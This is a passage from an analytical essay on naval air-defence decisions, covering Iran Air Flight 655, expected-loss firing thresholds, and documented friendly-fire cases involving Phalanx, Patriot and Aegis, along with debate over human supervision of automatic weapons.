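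Ding also draws on a theory about the airliner's track number. Vincennes first called it 4474, while Sides called it 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two tracks to the same aircraft and adopted 4131. 4474 then passed to an American naval aircraft far away over the Gulf of Oman. According to the theory, somebody on Vincennes asked about 4474 and got the details of the naval aircraft, which was descending to land on a carrier.

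Fogarty found that no track crossover had occurred on the data link, but an operator could still have used an old track number. His timeline shows that one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. The American aircraft was then flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Vincennes later reported a speed of 445 knots for the airliner, which never flew that fast. The similar speeds could be a coincidence, but they make the theory more plausible.

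Fogarty raised a simpler possibility, that the coordinator called out the aircraft's decreasing distance and others heard it as altitude. In either case, a clear on-screen sign that the aircraft was climbing would have given the crew a chance to catch the mistake. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe recommended further work on the displays.

Ding points out that the official report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. He rightly argues that the finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" does not show that the design was good. But the correct altitude was available to anyone who looked, and Sides's crew read it correctly. The display made the altitude easier to misread, while stress and expectation help to explain why so many people accepted the mistake.

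### How certain should a captain be before firing?

Fear of another Stark would have affected how much certainty Rogers required before firing. The false signal and the reports of a descent affected how certain he was. A simple formula separates the two. Suppose that only lives count, that firing certainly prevents an attack, and that holding fire certainly lets it succeed. Let:

- p be the probability that the aircraft is attacking
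- W be the number of people who die if the captain fires wrongly
- L be the number who die if he holds fire wrongly

Firing costs (1 − p) × W lives on average, and holding fire costs p × L. The captain should therefore fire only if:

p > W / (W + L)

If firing wrongly kills 290 people (W), as on Flight 655, and failing to fire at a real attacker kills 37, as on Stark, firing is justified only when the probability of an attack is above 290/327, or about 89 per cent. For a missile with nobody aboard, W is close to zero, so almost any real chance of an attack justifies firing.

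Rogers thought the aircraft was an F-14, which carries two people, not an airliner full of passengers. If he had been certain of that, the threshold would have been 2/39, or about 5 per cent. The misidentification therefore raised his estimate of the danger and also made him think a mistake would kill far fewer people.

Even a small chance that the aircraft was an airliner could make firing the worse choice. If Rogers had put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent and divided the rest between a harmless F-14 and an airliner, holding fire would have led to an average of 18.5 deaths. Firing would have led to more once the chance of an airliner exceeded about 6 per cent. The officer's call of "possible COMAIR" therefore deserved attention even if Rogers thought an airliner unlikely.

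These figures are only illustrative. The formula gives all lives equal weight, whereas a captain has a special duty to his crew. It leaves out legal duties and the risk of a wider war. It also assumes that an attack on Vincennes would have killed as many people as the attack on Stark. If it would have killed 100, the threshold for an airliner would fall to 74 per cent. Most importantly, the formula treats a decision to hold fire as final, when a captain may be able to wait for better information.

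### How often did a suspicious flight become an attack?

A sensible starting estimate for p in the formula is the share of similar flights that had led to attacks. Before the attack on Stark, Iraq had flown about 330 anti-shipping missions in nine months without attacking an American warship. Including the flight that hit Stark, there was one such attack in about 331 missions, or 0.3 per cent.

Again using Stark's 37 deaths, shooting at a single-seat Iraqi Mirage would have saved lives on average only if the chance that it was attacking was above 1/38, or 2.6 per cent. The base rate was well below this threshold, so shooting at Iraqi aircraft only because they were hunting for ships would have killed more people than it saved. Most of these flights probably never came near an American ship, so the risk was higher from one that turned towards Stark. Behaviour that an attacker was about nine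 times as likely to show as a harmless aircraft would have been enough to reach the threshold. The turn and the radar lock-ons might have met that standard, particularly if the pilot had also ignored a warning.

This partly excuses Stark's watch for expecting nothing to happen, but not for failing to prepare, because a radio call or a turn was worth making even if an attack was very unlikely.

Iraq's record was of little use to Rogers in judging an aircraft from Iran. The US Department of Defense report also gives figures for Bandar Abbas, which were more relevant. One F-14 patrol had flown from there on each of the previous eight days, and on the last two it had begun at around 10:30, close to the time Flight 655 took off. The airport had ten civilian flights scheduled for 3 July, but only Flight 655 was due to cross the Gulf to Dubai. The aircraft could therefore reasonably have been either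 an F-14 or an airliner.

Even if the aircraft had been an F-14, it might not have been attacking. Fogarty found no record of Iranian F-14s bombing ships, and the last confirmed attack on shipping by any Iranian fighter had been five months earlier. The fighting that morning made an attack more likely than usual, but Rogers needed to be nearly certain of one if the aircraft might be an airliner, and this record gives little support for such certainty.

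### Why the argument for automatic fire does not extend to aircraft

The case for letting Phalanx fire automatically depends on the target being a missile, with nobody aboard and no need to judge intent once it is flying at the ship. An aircraft has people aboard, and its course and speed do not show what its pilot means to do. Flight 655 flew almost straight towards a warship because its route went that way.

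Phalanx has about five seconds to shoot at an Exocet, while Rogers had more than three minutes to decide whether to fire on Flight 655. That was uncomfortably short, but it was enough to check an altitude reading twice, and a faster decision would have removed that opportunity. An automatic weapon may still be the better choice if its rule reliably excludes aircraft with people aboard. This is much easier to achieve with a gun that fires only at close range than with a missile that can hit an aircraft ten miles away.

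A good automatic defence against missiles could even give a captain reason to be more patient with aircraft, because wrongly holding fire would be less likely to be fatal. If the defence saved the ship in half of all attacks, the average loss from wrongly holding fire would fall from 37 lives to 18.5, and the threshold for shooting at a possible airliner would rise from 89 to 94 per cent.

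## What has happened when ships' automatic defences were switched on?

An automatic defence can make a captain more patient with aircraft only if he trusts it to shoot at missiles and nothing else. Crews have relied on such defences in combat since at least 1991, but few cases are public, and the published accounts of several omit which mode the defence was in. This section also includes two shootdowns by Patriot, the US Army's land-based air defence system, because a psychologist who worked on it for decades has explained how its crews came to use automatic mode.

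| Case | Mode | Who decided to fire | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Missouri, 25 February 1991 | Automatic | Nobody; its Phalanx guns stayed silent | A British destroyer shot down the Iraqi missile |
| USS Jarrett, the same day | Automatic | The machine | About four rounds hit Missouri, hurting nobody |
| Yugiri, 4 June 1996 | Not stated | The gunnery officer | An American aircraft lost, its crew rescued |
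| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | Not stated for this shot | Unclear; the system had misclassified the aircraft | Two airmen dead |
| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, with launchers in standby | The machine, once an officer had the launchers made ready | One pilot dead |
| USS Gravely, 30 January 2024 | Not stated | Unknown | A missile destroyed about a mile from the ship |
| USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024 | Not stated | The captain | One American jet lost, another narrowly missed |

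### Jarrett's gun and Missouri's chaff

At about 04:52 on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri as it shelled the coast of Kuwait, according to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. One soon fell into the sea. An American aircraft had seen the launches, and Missouri's crew launched decoys and switched their four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but the guns did not fire. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, the decoys confused the second missile, which crossed close behind the battleship before the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down.

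Missouri's crew had done the two things that Stark's crew failed to do in time. They were already at war and had a report of the launch, so their success is little evidence of how a peacetime watch would perform. But they did keep the gun in standby until there was a threat, and then changed the setting fast enough.

That afternoon, Iraqi troops blew up an oil well ashore, and the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, mistook the smoke for a sign of a missile launch and warned the other ships. Missouri fired chaff, which fell between the battleship and USS Jarrett, a frigate of Stark's class. Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

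The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, a report largely about exposure to depleted uranium, places the burst during the Silkworm attack. TWZ's order of events is more convincing because it accounts for two separate alarms and explains why Jarrett's gun did not fire during the first, when the missile was out of range. In both accounts, the gun was in automatic mode and its target was chaff.

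Jarrett was two to three miles away, so the rounds had lost most of their energy. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four hit the ship. Three bounced off and left dents, and one went through thin plating into a guest berth.

The gun fired automatically, in a mode that people had selected. It is less clear whether the gun was faulty. The earlier version of the Pentagon's report, *Friendly Fire Incident Descriptions*, attributes the burst to an "anomaly" and the later version to a malfunction, but neither explains what went wrong. "Malfunction" seems fair, because the gun's program is supposed to pick out objects that move like missiles, and chaff is a cloud of metal strips that drifts down to the sea. But the program may have worked as written, and nobody had considered chaff from a nearby ship. Engineers would have to fix a malfunction, whereas officers could have prevented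 a problem of this second kind by agreeing where chaff could be allowed to fall while a nearby gun was in automatic mode.

Jarrett's gun damaged a ship it was not aiming at. The earlier comparison omitted this kind of harm, counting only the harmless craft an automatic weapon would shoot down. Phalanx's rounds fly well beyond its effective range, so a crew operating close to other ships must consider what lies behind the target as well as what the target is.

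### Yugiri and the towed target

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii, during the multinational exercise RIMPAC. The aircraft was towing a target for gunnery practice. A burst from Yugiri's Phalanx set the Intruder's engines on fire and knocked out its hydraulics, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected, and Yugiri's crew rescued them.

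A Japanese navy official said at first that a mechanical problem might have been to blame, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), and the ships in the exercise stopped using live ammunition. Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reported that Japan's chief of naval operations later ruled out mechanical failure and blamed the crew. In October Japan's Defense Agency reported that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

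The exercise may have left Yugiri's crew very little margin. A senior Japanese defence official said the target was on a cable only 100 yards long, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996), although aircraft can tow such targets as much as three miles behind them. If the official's figure was right, the target followed the aircraft by about 0.6 seconds, at an assumed speed of 150 metres per second. A target three miles back would have followed by about 32 seconds, long enough for the crew to see the aircraft safely past before they released the gun.

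None of these accounts gives the gun's mode. The order to fire shows that a person started the engagement, but the gun's own radar may have selected the aircraft instead of the target, which was made of radar-reflecting material so that the gun would lock on to it. Even so, this was mainly an operator's error, because the officer released the weapon while an aircraft with two people aboard was in front of it.

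### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of what went wrong with it in 2003. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes semi-automatic and automatic modes on Patriot much like those on ships.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, busier skies, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning it could not handle ambiguous cases reliably. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for a person to approve each shot, and its apparent success led to complacency.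 Afterwards the Army reduced its crews' training and experience, although Hawley had warned about this use of automation in a 1992 paper.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes on radars, and the crew's rules allowed them to engage it in self-defence. Commanders then tried to add a check before each shot. They left the system in automatic but ordered the launchers into standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready.

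Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

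On Stark, Phalanx did not fire when the crew needed it because it had been left in standby. In Iraq, taking the launchers out of standby caused an unintended missile launch. In both cases, the effect of one setting depended on another setting or on someone else's action, and the person in charge either did not know the system's state or lost track of it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in Iraq for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

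Automatic systems can also fail by not firing. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, the cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but nobody gave it priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. A crew that trusts such a system has no obvious reason to suspect that it has stopped working.

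### Gravely's last-second shot

From October 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked shipping and warships in the Red Sea. By December 2024 they had tried to engage US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in a Navy investigation cited by Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). This is the largest body of combat experience with modern ship defences, but few details are public.

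On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, American officials told CNN. If the missile was flying as fast as an Exocet, it was then about five seconds from the ship.

Gravely's shot is the closest recorded case to what advocates of automatic fire say would have happened on Stark. It shows that Phalanx can stop a cruise missile in combat at about the range Stark would have needed. But one success does not show how often Phalanx works, because a gun that fails half the time still has an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

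The Gravely case also doesn't settle the argument about automatic and manual modes. The gun was more likely in automatic, because there were about five seconds to shoot, but an operator already at the panel could have fired it by hand. The crew were also fighting a campaign and expected missiles, so if the gun was in automatic, someone alert had probably set it that way.

### Gettysburg and the returning jets

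On 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile hit one jet, and both crew members ejected in time. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times reports that Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The crew believed the jets were Houthi anti-ship missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the carrier's group did face real anti-ship missiles around that time, and shot down two of them and two attack drones.

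The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. It attributed the launches from Gettysburg to the captain's decision, which it found "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. The published accounts do not give the mode of the ship's Aegis system. But if the captain decided to engage, Aegis was not acting alone, and people chose the wrong target, as they did with Iran Air Flight 655.

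TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times describe how the captain came to be so badly informed:

- Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole group, but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.
- Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening.
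- The ship's IFF (friend-or-foe) equipment had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
- The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.
- Observers on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

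After the first launch, somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The second missile left the ship only about a minute after the first, but the officer responsible for passing on an order to cease fire did not do so for almost five minutes. Lack of time explains only part of the failure. The captain's team had a chance to correct him but, in the investigators' words, "was unable to help him".

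Stark's watch expected peace and Gettysburg's expected their equipment to work, and both kept believing this despite evidence to the contrary. Gettysburg's crew were in the middle of a battle, so being more alert to danger would not have helped them and may have made things worse.

The real Aegis rules are secret, but the published example for the Ship Self-Defense System would probably have spared at least the first jet. It sets a minimum speed of 500 knots, and a jet slowing down to land on a carrier flies far below that. The rule also spares aircraft that send a valid reply to the coded identification signal, but this protection would not have worked because the IFF equipment was broken. Without the minimum speed, an automatic rule could have led to the captain's mistake sooner.

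The accounts also differ on who or what was responsible. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a crew who did not challenge the decision forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention the faulty equipment. Yet according to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem in Aegis affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in the system. Someone who read only the summary would think worse of the crew than the full investigation justifies.

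The Navy relieved the captain about a month after the shootdown but has not published what happened to anyone else. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. No senior officer in Stark's chain of command is on record as saying anything similar.

### Naval combat in 2025 and 2026

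On 28 April 2025 the carrier Truman turned hard to evade a Houthi ballistic missile, and an F/A-18 that sailors were towing in the hangar fell overboard with its tractor. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames the aircraft's brakes and poor communication between the bridge and the hangar. It does not report whether any ship fired at the missile or, if one did, what mode its defences were in.

A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that more than 30 American surface ships took part in these operations. He said the fighting had revealed faults in Aegis software, each of which posed some risk to crews defending their ships. He did not distinguish faults that affect automatic firing from those that mislead the people giving the orders.

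The public argument about automated weapons in 2026 has mostly concerned uses other than ship self-defence. The paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation discusses the American war with Iran, but there it covers software that helps staff find and choose targets to attack. A crew defending their ship against a missile face a much narrower question, and the paper offers no evidence about how crews have answered it.

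### What the record cannot show

People gave the order in the Yugiri, Gettysburg and Iran Air Flight 655 cases, while a machine chose the target in Jarrett's. This three-to-one count doesn't show that people make mistakes three times as often as machines, because nobody outside the navies knows how many hours ships have spent in each mode.

The missing figure matters, and a short calculation shows how much of it a navy would need. Suppose that mistaken firings happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per hour in automatic mode. The chance of seeing none in T hours is:

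P(none) = e^(−λT)

The earlier illustration for the Ship Self-Defense System allowed one mistaken Phalanx firing in 10,000 hours. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher, a navy would need about 30,000 hours in automatic without a mistaken firing, because the chance of seeing none in that time at the allowed rate is e^(−3), or about 0.05. This would take a single ship nearly three and a half years, but thirty ships, roughly the number that fought in the recent operations, could do it in six weeks.

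So the US Navy may well have enough hours already, if its ships ran their guns in automatic for a fair part of those deployments. But the hours would have to be in the right conditions. Jarrett's gun went wrong when a neighbouring ship fired chaff, a weakness that a year in empty water would not have revealed.

In a rare published figure for Patriot, Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among its 11 engagements in 2003, or about 18 per cent. He describes all 11 as engagements of ballistic missiles, which does not fit his own account of the Tornado. This share of engagements is not a rate over time, because it leaves out all the hours in which the system correctly did not fire.

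The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. A navy can hardly conceal a shot that brings down an ally's aircraft, but a burst into empty sea may be recorded only in the ship's log. Successes are also easy to miss, because a navy has good reason not to tell an enemy how close a missile came, and when several defences act at once it can be hard to tell which one worked. On the morning of the Silkworm attack, Missouri's guns were in automatic and did not fire at the friendly missiles in the air or the decoys around the ship. Such cases are as relevant as Jarrett's mistake, but few people would think to record them.

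### What can the supervising person still do?

Bode and Watts argue that operators now supervise air defences without the time or understanding to judge them, and that militaries have come to accept this smaller human role as normal without ever debating it. They see better training as necessary but doubt that it can solve the problem, because the job itself makes operators likely to fail.

Hawley, who spent his career trying to make the job possible, largely agrees. The general who asked for his help in 2004 described an operator's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at staying alert through the boredom and at building the understanding of the situation they would need to intervene well. Hawley says the requirement for "positive human control" has come to mean little more than "a warm body" at the console, and that a badly trained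 crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice.

Robert Work replies that the decision that matters is whether to activate the weapon. Missouri's crew made that decision when they took the guns out of standby, and they had little to supervise after that.

But the reply holds only if people know what they are activating. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers made ready did not realise that this would, in effect, activate an automatic weapon. According to *Machine Failing*, Hawley also found that an early version of the Patriot controls was so sensitive that an insect landing on them could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that the design of newer weapons largely determines how well anyone can oversee them, so buyers should demand proof before they sign a contract.

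The cases suggest a few things that a supervisor can usefully do. Most of them come before any missile appears:

- **Know the whole configuration**, including what will happen when somebody lifts a hold or ends a standby.
- **Check the equipment that protects friends.** Gettysburg's watch would have had good reason to distrust an "unknown" label if they had known that their IFF was broken.
- **Keep track of friendly ships, aircraft and chaff**, and take the gun out of automatic when they have to come close.
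- **Stop the next shot.** Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, and Gettysburg's crew had about a minute between launches, so supervision after the first shot is not always futile.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bode and Watts want people to have control when a weapon is used, not only when engineers design it. An officer who switches a gun to automatic because a missile is approaching is making a decision at the point of use. The two sides still disagree about whether a person must also be able to question each target. When the target is an aircraft, the crew may have minutes to do so, and both Vincennes and Gettysburg show what can happen when a crew uses that time badly.

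Requiring a person to approve every target can make a defence too slow. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for permission. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at.
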